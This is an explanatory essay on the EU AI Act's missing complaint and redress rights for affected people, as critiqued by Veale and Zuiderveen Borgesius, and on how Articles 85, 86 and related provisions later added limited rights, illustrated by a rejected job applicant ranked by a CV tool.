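# Zuiderveen Borgesius and Veale on missing rights and redress for people affected by AI systems

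## How the 2021 proposal was to be enforced, and where the affected person stood

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amended it and adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The law covers software that employers, schools, benefits offices and police forces use to make or prepare decisions about people, as well as AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices.

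Michael Veale, in 2021 a lecturer in digital rights and regulation at University College London, works on data protection law, machine learning and human-computer interaction. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a professor at Radboud University in the Netherlands, works on privacy, discrimination and other human rights questions raised by new technologies. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), published a few months after the Commission's draft, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius examined the draft in light of some four decades of EU product safety law. They found sensible elements but also severe weaknesses, including that the draft gave people affected by AI systems no right to complain to a regulator or go to court.

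The 2021 proposal took much of its wording, and its whole system of enforcement, from the law on products such as toys and lifts.

### Product safety law, from requirement to CE mark

The New Legislative Framework is the EU's common scheme for product safety law. It began in 1985 as the New Approach, and a 2008 decision supplies standard wording that later product laws reuse. It rests on the idea that manufacturers should check their own products because they know the design and production best. By contrast, a public authority, such as the European Medicines Agency, assesses a medicine before anyone may sell it.

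For products such as children's trampolines, EU legislators first write *essential requirements* into law, which are broad demands about safety rather than measurements. Private standardisation bodies, chiefly CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation), then turn these demands into *harmonised standards* that engineers can test against, on a mandate from the Commission. Trampolines have one (EN 71-14:2018), and so do chemistry sets. In theory, a manufacturer may leave the standard aside and interpret the law for itself. If it follows the standard, it enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming the product meets the legal requirements.

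The next step is *conformity assessment*, which checks that the product meets the requirements. For some products the manufacturer does this alone, under what the law calls internal control. Others also need the approval of a *notified body*, typically a private certification firm that the manufacturer chooses and that holds a national accreditation. The German and Austrian TÜV groups are among the largest of these firms, and the Dutch Liftinstituut certifies lifts. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product, which gives it free movement, so the trampoline can be sold in every member state.

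Public authorities mostly become involved once a product is on the market. Each member state has *market surveillance authorities*, usually government departments or regulatory agencies, which check these products. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, they have wide powers to demand information, impose penalties, withdraw products and oblige online intermediaries to stop offering them. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 sets out these powers. It also requires the authorities to have procedures for following up complaints, and to take complaints into account when deciding what to inspect.

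### The same scheme applied to AI

The European Commission based its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU align national laws so that the internal market works. Some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and the Commission argued that differing national rules would split the market and leave companies unsure which ones applied to them. The proposal's stated aims were to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and to let AI systems move freely across borders. Only the limits on police use of live biometric identification, such as facial recognition in the street, were based on Article 16, which concerns data protection.

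Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius sort the draft's rules by four levels of risk. The Commission wanted to ban a few practices completely or almost completely, including certain manipulative systems and social scoring by public authorities. Most of the duties applied to high-risk systems. Chatbots, deepfakes and a few other systems would have had to meet transparency rules, and for everything else the draft only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

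A system counted as high-risk if it was a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needed third-party assessment under other EU law. It also counted if its use was listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democracy.

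The Commission adapted the product scheme to these systems. The essential requirements became a chapter on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for use, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Following harmonised standards would again create a presumption of conformity. The *provider* took the manufacturer's role, and was defined as the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

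In seven of the eight Annex III areas, the provider would usually assess its own system without a notified body. Biometric systems could need one, but a provider that had fully applied harmonised standards could still choose to assess its own system. The Commission defended self-assessment by arguing that the sector was very innovative and that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate. After the assessment, the provider would sign a declaration of conformity, keep it available for ten years, affix the CE mark and enter its Annex III system in a public EU database.

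The proposal placed fewer duties on the organisation that uses a system in its work, which it called the "user" and the adopted Act calls the *deployer*. The user had to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs under its control, and ensure any input data it controlled were relevant. If it saw a risk, it had to stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, no earlier law under the New Legislative Framework had placed duties on users after installation or first use.

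Enforcement would fall mainly to market surveillance authorities. Each member state would designate a national supervisory authority, which would normally do the market surveillance as well, and could give the work to existing authorities. Financial supervisors would supervise banks, and either data protection authorities or the existing overseers of police and migration services would cover those fields. At EU level, the Commission proposed a new European Artificial Intelligence Board to advise and help national authorities cooperate. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft estimated that all this would require 1 to 25 full-time posts per member state, depending on what each country already had.

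On paper these authorities would have been strong. Besides the powers of the 2019 regulation, they would have had:

- full access to a provider's training, validation and testing data, and to source code where they needed it to judge conformity;
- a duty to evaluate a system if they had sufficient reason to think that it put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, and to order its correction, withdrawal or recall if it broke the rules;
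- the power to order measures against a system that complied with every rule and presented a risk all the same.

Fines could reach €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, for prohibited practices and for breaches of the data requirements. The ceiling for most other breaches was €20 million or 4%. Each member state would decide whether and to what extent to fine its own public bodies.

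An authority would learn of problems mainly through reports passed from the deployer to the provider and then to the authority. The provider would have to report a serious incident, or a malfunction that breached fundamental rights law, within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Equality bodies and other public bodies that enforce that law could demand the documentation of an Annex III system. If that was not enough to establish whether a breach had occurred, they could ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

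The *affected person*, someone about whom an organisation uses an AI system, had no role in this chain. The draft's 44 definitions include provider, user, importer, distributor and authorised representative, with "operator" covering all five, but no term for an affected person such as a job applicant or benefit claimant. The draft mentions complainants once, in an article on fines against the EU's own institutions. That article would have required the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees those institutions, to involve any complainants closely in the proceedings.

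### What the GDPR gives an individual

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, centres on the person whose data an organisation handles. That person has rights against the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Articles 77 to 80 give her ways to enforce those rights.

Under Article 77 of the GDPR, anyone who considers that the use of her personal data infringes the regulation can complain to a supervisory authority, the independent national regulator for data protection. The article, reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Civil Measures*, mentions in particular the authority where she lives, where she works or where the alleged infringement took place. The authority must then inform her of the progress and outcome of her complaint, and tell her that she can go to court.

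Article 78 of the GDPR gives the affected person a judicial remedy against the data protection authority, which means she can take it to court. She can challenge a legally binding decision that concerns her. She can also go to court if the authority does not handle her complaint, or does not inform her of its progress or outcome within three months.

Under Article 79 of the GDPR, an affected person can take the organisation to court without first complaining to the regulator. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Parallel remedies under the GDPR* describes this as a right to an effective judicial remedy against the controller or the *processor*, a company that handles data on a controller's behalf. In 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a person may complain to the regulator and go to court at the same time, and independently of each other.

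Few people will want to lodge a complaint or bring a case alone. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person mandate a non-profit body active in data protection to do either on her behalf. Member states may also allow such bodies to act without a mandate.

### A rejected job applicant in 2021

Suppose a woman applies for an office job. The employer has bought a tool that ranks CVs, a recruiter reads only the top twenty, and hers is not among them. She receives a rejection and suspects that the tool ranked her lower because of the two years she spent at home with a small child.

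Under the GDPR, the employer is the controller of the data in her CV. She could complain about the employer to the data protection authority in the country where she lives, for instance because it used her data unfairly or failed to tell her about automated decision-making. If the authority rejected the complaint, or she heard nothing for three months, she could take the authority to court. She could also sue the employer without first complaining to the authority. She could sue the software company too if it processed the CVs for the employer and broke its own duties under the GDPR. A digital rights organisation could complain or sue on her behalf.

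Each of these routes depends on a breach of data protection law. She could argue that the software company had not properly tested its tool on women with career breaks, but only indirectly, as evidence that the use of her data was unfair. Sex discrimination would be a separate claim under equality law.

Most of what the 2021 proposal would have added concerned the two companies. It classed recruitment tools as high-risk because they can appreciably affect people's career prospects and livelihoods and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination, including against women. The software company, as provider, would have had to examine its training data for possible biases, test and document the tool, and design it so that a recruiter could disregard a ranking. The company would then have assessed its own compliance. The employer, as deployer, would have had to follow the instructions for using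 the tool and watch for problems. A market surveillance authority that found a breach could have fined the software company and ordered it to correct or withdraw the tool.

The applicant could have looked the tool up in the public database and read its instructions for use if she knew which tool it was, but the proposal did not oblige the employer to tell her. The duties to notify people covered chatbots, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and deepfakes, but not CV rankings. She could have written to the market surveillance authority, which under the 2019 regulation would have had some procedure for following up her letter. But the proposal gave her no right to lodge a complaint there, to hear the outcome, or to seek a judicial remedy if the authority did nothing. It also gave her no right to sue either company for breaking the new rules.

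The European Commission seems to have expected redress to come through other laws. One of its criteria for adding new uses to Annex III was the extent to which existing EU law already offered effective redress. The Commission wrote in its memorandum that transparency and traceability, together with strong checks after a system reached the market, would make "effective redress for affected persons" possible. In the applicant's case, logs of the ranking and records of the company's bias checks would have existed, and an equality body could have obtained them. She would still have had to bring her own claim under the GDPR or equality law.

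## The 2021 argument that affected people had no complaint and no redress

On 10 May 2021, nineteen days after the Commission presented its draft AI Act, Melanie Fink, an assistant professor at Leiden University, pointed out in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Access to Justice* (2021) that the draft set up new authorities but gave individuals no way to complain to them. Fink was writing about public bodies, which EU law obliges to give reasons for their decisions so that the person concerned can spot an error and challenge it. Fink doubted that this duty would work as well once officials relied on AI. The official reason may amount to "because the machine said so", since nobody can fully explain the output of some systems and people tend to defer to what a computer suggests.

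The draft required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret their output, but it did not oblige the deployer to pass any of this information on to the person whose case it was deciding. Fink wanted the law to specify what reasons an authority must give when it has used AI, and to let people take their case to an independent body. EU law already had similar procedures elsewhere, such as the one for complaints about breaches of fundamental rights by Frontex, the EU's border agency.

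The data protection authorities made a broader version of the point in June. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopted *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) on the draft. In paragraph 18, they observed that the draft never referred to the individual affected by an AI system, called this a "blind spot", and urged legislators to address that person's rights and remedies explicitly. They also asked for a single contact point for individuals for each AI system, and for supervisors whose independence would be guaranteed by law. They had an interest in the outcome because they recommended data protection authorities as the supervisors, but anyone could check the draft's list of definitions and confirm that it left out affected individuals.

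Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite the opinion, and their own contribution was to make the omission part of an argument about enforcement. Smuha and colleagues (2021), in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, also found a "complete lack of procedural rights for individuals" and no adequate complaints mechanism.

### What was missing, and what was not

The paper compares the draft with the GDPR, under which a person can complain to the regulator and take the regulator to court over the result. The 2021 proposal gave people no comparable rights against a market surveillance authority, and no right to sue a provider or deployer for breaching the new rules. The GDPR also allows consumer groups and other organisations to bring representative complaints, but the draft had no equivalent.

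Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that litigants in national tort cases (civil claims for compensation) might still be able to argue that courts should take standards like the draft's into account. The rejected job applicant could say that a careful software company would have examined its training data for bias, as the Act required, and that this one was negligent because it had not. She could use the breach as evidence, but the Act would not give her a right to sue, so she would still have to satisfy her own country's rules on fault, damage and causation.

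An authority also could not simply ignore complaints from the public. In its "Blue Guide", a handbook on EU product rules, the Commission tells member states to give consumers and other interested parties an opportunity to complain, and to follow up complaints appropriately. The binding text, the 2019 regulation on market surveillance, is less demanding. On the paper's reading, it gives a complaint the same status as any other source of information. EU law does not oblige the authority to give the person who complains a decision that she could then challenge.

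### Who could challenge a weak regulator

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius worry mainly that regulators will do too little. Only those with obligations under the draft could contest an authority's decisions. A job applicant marked down by a CV-ranking tool could not challenge a decision to leave it on sale, though the company selling it could challenge an order to withdraw it. An authority would therefore face little risk of litigation unless it acted. National administrative law might have allowed other people to bring challenges in some countries, but the draft did nothing to ensure this. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that the draft "lacks a bottom-up force to hold regulators to account for weak enforcement".

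The authority would also have had limited information, because it depended mainly on companies to report problems they had often caused themselves.

Their example of what complaints can achieve is *Schrems* (Case C-362/14), which the Court of Justice decided in 2015 under the data protection law that preceded the GDPR. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection authority in 2013 that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States. Edward Snowden had just disclosed the extent of American surveillance, and Schrems argued that US law did not protect the data adequately. The authority declined to investigate because it considered itself bound by Safe Harbour, a scheme the Commission had approved in 2000 for transfers to American companies that signed up to certain privacy principles.

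Schrems took the authority to the Irish High Court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice. The Court held that a national authority must examine such a complaint with due diligence even if the Commission has approved the transfers, and that a person whose complaint it rejects must be able to challenge the rejection in court. The Court also struck down the Commission's decision, so thousands of companies lost their legal basis for moving data across the Atlantic.

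Schrems reached the Court of Justice because he could sue the regulator that had rejected his complaint. Under the 2021 proposal, an affected person in his position would probably have been unable to challenge the rejection.

Schrems later crowdfunded an organisation that brings complaints for other people. It lodged complaints against Google, Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook on the day the GDPR became enforceable, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025). The 2021 proposal gave such organisations no role. They have lawyers and can collect many similar cases, whereas a single applicant sees only their own rejection letter.

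The public database of high-risk systems has the same gap. The European Commission wanted it to let authorities, deployers and "other interested people" verify whether a system complied with the rules. Providers would upload their instructions for use, except for systems in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. An employer that built its own hiring tool would count as both provider and deployer and would have to register it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered this requirement important for accountability, though they expected some firms to object that it exposed trade secrets.

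Suppose a journalist reads in the database that a provider warns employers never to reject candidates on its system's score alone, then finds an employer that ignores the warning. She can publish the story or write to the authority, with no guarantee that it will act. The paper argues that without clear complaint rights, enforcement from below using the database would be "significantly hampered".

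### Product regulators and the welfare state

The paper gives several reasons to doubt that the authorities are well suited to the work, which makes these gaps more serious. Only the draft's rules on high-risk systems follow the product safety model. Its bans and transparency duties also govern what deployers do, and the Commission brought deployers within the authorities' reach simply by adding "user" to the product rules' term "economic operator". Officials used to checking goods would have to look for synthetic content on social networks, assess manipulative digital practices by any professional user, and scrutinise the digital welfare state, the software governments use to handle benefits and look for fraud.

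The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to oversee data protection. Market surveillance authorities, which are often government departments, had no such guarantee of independence. One department could therefore have supervised another's system for detecting benefits fraud, and the country could have chosen not to fine its own public bodies. A claimant whom the system had wrongly flagged would have had no right to make the supervising department investigate.

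Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also call the Commission's estimate of 1 to 25 extra full-time posts per member state dangerously optimistic, and note that the larger data protection authorities have hundreds of staff. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission counted only additions to existing bodies, while the figures for data protection authorities include all their staff. Still, at the low end of the estimate, a country would have gained one person to help cover recruitment, schools, credit, benefits and the rest of Annex III.

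Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius offer the EU Timber Regulation of 2010 as a better model. The regulation, which lies outside the New Legislative Framework, sets duties for businesses that put timber on the EU market. They say campaign groups and others can submit "substantiated concerns", which the authority must accept, and that it should then "endeavour" to check the company concerned. Under a similar rule for AI, an equality organisation could submit test results suggesting that a CV tool marks down women with career breaks, and the authority should then try to inspect the provider.

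The proposal is modest. The paper takes it from a recital, a passage in a law's preamble that explains the law but is not binding by itself. An authority can also endeavour and fail, and the paper does not describe any right to go to court when that happens. The model would have given outsiders with evidence a way to approach the authority, which again suits organisations better than individuals.

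### Did other laws already provide the redress?

The Commission's answer to this criticism was already in the memorandum to its draft. The Commission expected "transparency and traceability of the AI systems" and later checks by authorities to make redress possible. The draft also left member states' enforcement of fundamental rights law unchanged and gave the enforcing bodies access to new documentation. On this view, the Act needed no remedies of its own because people could bring claims under data protection and equality law, using evidence the Act would provide.

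The legislators kept part of this defence even when they added a right to complain. In Recital 170 of the adopted Act, they wrote that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to those whose rights AI systems harm.

Margot Kaminski, an American law professor, raised the same possibility in *The Law of AI* (2021), a friendly review of the paper. She wished that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had spent more time on the missing rights, and wondered whether the lack of those rights was a real problem or whether other EU laws let affected people take part anyway. Her question is fair, and the paper barely addresses it.

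The defence works best when an equality body takes up a discrimination case, since the body could use its new powers to obtain the provider's documentation. That would have been a real gain for a woman who suspects that a ranking tool penalised her for raising a child.

But most of the new transparency measures gave her no information. Companies kept the logs and gave the documentation to authorities that asked for it. The employer did not have to mention the ranking tool, so she would have had to suspect that it was being used before anyone could trace anything for her.

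The other laws also leave gaps. The GDPR binds controllers and processors, and a company that only sells a ranking tool for the employer to run on its own computers may be neither. If it failed to test the tool properly, it could breach the AI Act without breaching the GDPR. The EDPB and EDPS also pointed out that the draft covered systems that can affect people's rights without processing personal data. A complaint to a data protection authority would not help with those systems.

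Fink found a further difficulty with claims against the EU's own bodies. The EU courts award damages only for sufficiently serious breaches, where a body has "manifestly and gravely" disregarded the limits on its discretion. They have also accepted that reasonable reliance on another authority's assessment may rule out liability. If this reasoning extended to officials who follow an AI system's recommendation, using AI would weaken a remedy that people already had.

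So the Commission was right that remedies existed, but only for breaches of other laws. An affected person could enforce the Act's new duties, such as a provider's duty to manage risks or to document its system, only if breaching them also violated an older law.

### If the GDPR is paralysed, what are complaints worth?

The paper's own evidence supports a more awkward objection. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe data protection law as "characterised by inaction and paralysis", citing a European Parliament resolution of March 2021. Yet people can complain under the GDPR. The paper infers that the AI Act, without complaints, would fare even worse, but one could just as well infer that complaints make little difference.

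A right to complain is clearly not sufficient, because it does not give a regulator money or the will to enforce, and handling complaints may even use up some of the money. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation*, the authorities' many duties consume resources and will keep all but the most focused from becoming aggressive enforcers. This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper's point about staffing, since an authority with five extra people and a duty to answer every complaint might have no time left to inspect anything. Under the Timber model, complainants must provide evidence first and not everyone is promised an answer, which would ease that problem but also give the individual less.

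It is harder to settle whether complaints are necessary. In principle, an independent and well-staffed authority could find unlawful systems without them, using the database and its full access to providers' data. The paper's argument concerns authorities that are reluctant or dependent on government. *Schrems* is decent evidence for that argument, because the regulator refused to act until an outsider went to court, but it is only one case with an unusually persistent litigant. The paper does not compare enforcement under laws with and without complaint rights, so its forecast for the AI Act was a plausible guess.

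The case for a right to complain also depends heavily on what complaints are for. Kaminski observed that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius treat the missing rights mainly as bad regulatory design, whereas lawyers who know the GDPR well would find the absence of individual rights "more shocking". If complaints are meant to keep regulators active, the GDPR's record weakens the case for them.

Fink instead starts from Article 47 of the Charter, which guarantees an effective remedy to anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated. That article ultimately calls for access to a court, and Fink presents complaints to an independent body as a supplement to court access. On this view, the applicant should get a hearing even if her case doesn't make the authority stricter with the next company, and slow enforcement of the GDPR is a reason to build her a better remedy rather than omit one.

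## How complaint and explanation rights entered the Act, 2021 to 2024

Campaign groups soon demanded amendments to add the missing rights. On 30 November 2021, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, and nine other groups published *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). The statement had 114 signatories at first and eventually 123, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

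The signatories wanted people to be able to rely in court on a right not to be subject to AI systems that posed an unacceptable risk or broke the Act's rules, and on a right to a clear explanation of decisions made with the help of any system the Act covered. They also asked for an effective remedy for individuals and groups, and for a procedure by which public interest organisations could complain to the national authority. These complaints would trigger an investigation, whereas under the Timber Regulation the authority should only "endeavour" to check.

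In February 2022 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) sent the Commission a letter, *Flaws in ex-post enforcement in the AI Act*, that dealt more closely with procedure. ICCL wanted authorities to act on complaints within fixed time limits. It also wanted complainants to have standing, so that they would take part in the case rather than only supply information, and a judicial remedy against "operators", a term that included both providers and deployers. It based these proposals on the GDPR's articles on complaints and court action.

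*Expert opinion*, Lilian Edwards's 2022 paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed a right to complain about every AI system, not only high-risk ones. Edwards also wanted representative actions like those in Article 80 of the GDPR, and a way for complaints to reach the people who design the systems. She doubted that national regulators could cope, since data protection authorities were already struggling with the GDPR. She therefore proposed an EU AI Ombudsman to collect complaints from all member states, look for patterns, and pass repeated ones to a regulator or court as "super-complaints" for priority treatment. This would help understaffed regulators decide what to inspect first, because three hundred letters about the same CV-ranking tool are stronger evidence of a problem than one rejected applicant's letter.

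The most complete list came in May 2022, in EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, which EDRi wrote with eight allies. They proposed a separate title of the Act on the rights of affected persons, containing:

- a right not to be subject to a system that breaks the Act;
- a right to information about the use and functioning of AI systems;
- a right to complain to the national authority;
- a right to representation, and a right for public interest organisations to complain themselves;
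- a judicial remedy against the authority;
- a remedy against the deployer.

EDRi did not list a remedy against the provider, so the rejected job applicant could have sued the employer but not the software company that failed to test the tool.

### What the Council and Parliament proposed

Officials from the member states worked on the draft under four successive Council presidencies, and ministers adopted the Council's position, known as a general approach, on 6 December 2022. It added Article 63(11), which allowed any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement to complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. The authority would take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures.

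The Council's complaint clause added little, because it refers to the 2019 market surveillance regulation, which already required authorities to have procedures for complaints and would have applied to AI systems anyway. The clause mostly clarified who could complain. The 2019 regulation mentions "consumer complaints" among the factors that guide inspections, and a job applicant or benefit claimant might have been unsure whether that included hers. The Council's text confirmed that it did, but gave her no right to a reply, an explanation or a court hearing.

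Parliament went much further in the amendments it adopted on 14 June 2023, which included a new chapter called "Remedies" (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024). Under Article 68a, people could complain, alone or as a group, if they considered that an AI system relating to them infringed the Act. They could complain to the authority where they lived or worked, or where the alleged infringement took place. The authority would have to inform them of the complaint's progress and outcome.

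Article 68b added the court remedy. A complainant could challenge a legally binding decision that concerned her. She could also sue the authority if it did not handle her complaint, or did not tell her about the complaint's progress or outcome within three months.

Parliament took these two articles from the GDPR without much care. Article 68b uses the GDPR term "data subject", meaning the person whose data an organisation handles, for the complainant. Article 68a requires the authority to mention the judicial remedy "pursuant to Article 78". Article 78 of the GDPR gives people the right to take the regulator to court, but Article 78 of the draft AI Act amended a directive on marine equipment.

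Article 68c gave people a right to an explanation from the deployer of any high-risk system. It covered decisions based on the system's output that had legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considered harmful to her health, safety, fundamental rights or socio-economic well-being. She could ask about the system's role in the decision, the decision's main parameters and the related input data. The applicant could therefore have learned that the tool had recorded her two years at home as a gap in employment.

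Even Parliament did not propose an individual right to sue a provider or deployer for breaking the Act, or EDRi's proposed right not to be subject to unlawful systems. Parliament's complaint right was also narrower than the Council's in one respect. Only natural persons could complain, and only about systems that related to them, so EDRi could not have complained in its own name.

It is unclear who persuaded Parliament. The amendments overlap heavily with what ICCL and EDRi had asked for, and Parliament added a formal reference to the joint opinion in which the EDPB and EDPS had called the absence of affected individuals from the proposal a "blind spot". The influence of Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius is harder to trace. ICCL cited their paper when discussing how hard market surveillance authorities would find it to investigate matters such as fake content and manipulation. Edwards cited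 it when discussing the danger that the Act would block stricter national rules. Neither citation concerns redress or shows that a lawmaker used the paper.

### Article 85: the right to complain

Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online.

The final text on complaints, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, repeats the Council's clause almost word for word. Parliament contributed the word "right" in the heading, the placement in a section called "Remedies", and the opening words, which preserve other administrative and judicial remedies. The final text omits the duty to report back, the three-month limit and the court remedy that Parliament had proposed.

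Any person or organisation with grounds to consider that someone has infringed the Act may complain. The complainant need not have suffered damage or have a personal stake in the case, which is also how the law firm Steptoe reads the Act in *EU AI Act Decoded*. A complaint can concern any of the Act's provisions, including those on banned practices and unlabelled deepfakes as well as high-risk systems. Edwards had asked for that breadth. Campaign groups can also complain in their own name, which Parliament's version would not have allowed.

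The authority's duties are equally light. It must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and follow its own procedures. If the applicant writes that she suspects the software company never tested its tool on women with career breaks, the authority might open an investigation, or it might file her letter with others and use them to plan next year's inspections. Article 85 does not entitle her to a decision, a deadline or news of the outcome. It also refers only to the "relevant" authority, whereas Parliament's version would have let her complain to the one where she lives.

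In 2026 the legislators had another chance to add such guarantees. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, gave the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, broad powers over certain AI systems. The AI Office may use these powers after an Article 85 complaint. If a national authority asks it to look into a case, it must say within four months whether it will use its powers and, if not, why, but a person who complains isn't entitled to such a reply.

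Companies that build general-purpose AI models into their own products also have a complaint route that individuals lack. They can complain to the European Commission that a model's developer has broken the Act, as the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains.

### Article 86: the right to an explanation

On explanations, Parliament won a right that the Council had not offered, though in a reduced form. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the following conditions apply:

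- **Who can ask.** An affected person can ask if a deployer has taken a decision about her. She asks the deployer, not the provider.
- **Which systems.** The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III. Critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, is excluded, and so is AI that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a product, such as a medical device.
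- **Which decisions.** The decision must have legal effects or affect her to a similarly significant degree. She must also consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- **What she receives.** The deployer owes her clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

Parliament's version covered every high-risk system and included the input data. Without that data, the applicant might learn that a tool ranked her CV 143rd and that the employer invited the top twenty, but not how the tool had processed her career break. She could request her personal data separately under the GDPR.

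The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" an AI system's output. Recital 171 sets a stricter test, that the decision be based "mainly" on the output. A recital can guide a court but cannot add a condition that the article lacks, so an employer whose recruiter looked at both the system's ranking and the CVs could argue that the right does not apply, but is not clearly exempt.

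The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not apply where EU law, or national law that complies with it, provides for an exception or restriction. Parliament would have required any such restriction to be necessary and proportionate and to respect the essence of fundamental rights. The final text requires only compliance with EU law, though the Charter imposes much the same test on laws that limit the rights it protects.

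The right also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, takes this to refer mainly to the GDPR, whose Articles 15 and 22 together give people information about certain automated decisions. On that reading, Article 86 matters most when a human makes the decision with a system's help. If the ranking alone had eliminated the applicant, her claim to an explanation would probably fall under the GDPR. She would turn to Article 86 if a recruiter had read her CV and rejected her because of the low rank.

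A person who does not know that an employer is using an AI tool on her cannot use the right to complain or the right to an explanation. The 2021 proposal did not require the employer to tell her. From 2 December 2027, Article 26(11) will require deployers of Annex III systems that make, or help to make, decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to such a system (text from activeMind.legal, date from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*). Separate EU rules apply to police use.

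According to the text at Mishcon de Reya, Recital 93 adds that the information should include the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the person's right to an explanation. Article 26(11) contains none of this, and neither provision mentions the product's name. The applicant may know that the employer used "a ranking tool" and still be unable to find it in the public database.

### Bodies that can act for her

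The 2021 proposal gave equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights the power to demand documentation on Annex III systems from companies and to request a technical test. The text adopted in 2024 (European Commission, *Article 77*) kept these powers and added that the documentation must be in accessible language. Each member state had to publish a list of these bodies by 2 November 2024.

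Under the Digital Omnibus, an equality body now requests the material through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary and without undue delay. The revised article is no longer limited to Annex III systems and requires the two authorities to cooperate closely. An equality body investigating the ranking tool can therefore ask for more, but it depends on the market surveillance authority to deliver it. The equality body must also keep what it receives confidential, so the applicant may benefit from the company's bias tests without seeing them.

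Article 110 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) allows collective actions over breaches of the Act by adding it to the list of laws in the Representative Actions Directive of 2020. Parliament had proposed this too. Under the directive, organisations that a member state has approved to bring such actions, such as consumer associations, can sue a business whose breach of a listed law harms consumers collectively. They can ask a court to stop the practice without proving that any individual lost money, and can seek compensation or other redress where EU or national law provides for it.

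This is the Act's only direct route to a civil court for breaches of its own rules, and it suits some affected people much better than others. Customers wrongly rejected by a bank's credit-scoring system are consumers dealing with a business. A benefit claimant dealing with a public office usually is not, and it is doubtful that a job applicant counts as a consumer.

### What the final text left out

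| Right | 2021 proposal | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the regulator | None beyond general product rules | Anyone; authority follows its own procedures | People to whom the system relates; authority reports progress and outcome | Anyone; authority follows its own procedures (Article 85) |
| Court review of the regulator | None for affected people | None for affected people | Yes, including after three months without news | None in the Act for complainants |
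| Suing the provider or deployer | None | None | None for individuals | None for individuals |
| Representation | None | Organisations can complain in their own name | Collective actions for consumers | Both (Articles 85 and 110) |
| Explanation | None | None | All high-risk systems, including input data | Most Annex III systems, without input data (Article 86) |

The most important gap for the 2021 argument is that the Act does not provide for court review of the regulator, the kind of review that made *Schrems* possible. Someone in Schrems's position can now submit a complaint about an AI system, and the authority has to consider it. If the authority does nothing, the complainant must find a remedy in national administrative law, as would have been the case under the 2021 proposal.

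The Act also has no equivalent of the individual representation that Article 80 of the GDPR allows. A campaign group can complain about the applicant's employer under Article 85, but only in its own name. The Act does not let the group exercise her right to an explanation on her behalf or bring her individual case to court.

The legislators explained in Recital 170 why they stopped there. They considered existing remedies effective and presented the right to complain as an addition. The recital does not list those remedies, but the obvious candidates are claims under the GDPR, equality law and national liability law. As in 2021, those claims help only if a breach of the Act also violates another law.

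EDRi and its allies had disputed the premise two years earlier. They argued that people would carry a heavy burden of proof while knowing little about the systems, and that equality law protects only certain characteristics. They also said that data protection law covers only personal data and "solely" automated processing. The claim about automated processing is too sweeping, because that limit applies only to the GDPR's special rules on automated decisions. The rest of the regulation applies whether or not a human takes part.

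Their point about proof is stronger, and the adopted Act partly addresses it. Once Article 26(11) applies, the employer will have to tell the applicant about the ranking tool. If she also uses Article 86 to get an explanation of the tool's role, she may have enough to begin a discrimination claim. The results of the company's bias tests would probably help her more, but neither article entitles her to them.

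## What the rights deliver in law and in practice, 2024 to 2026

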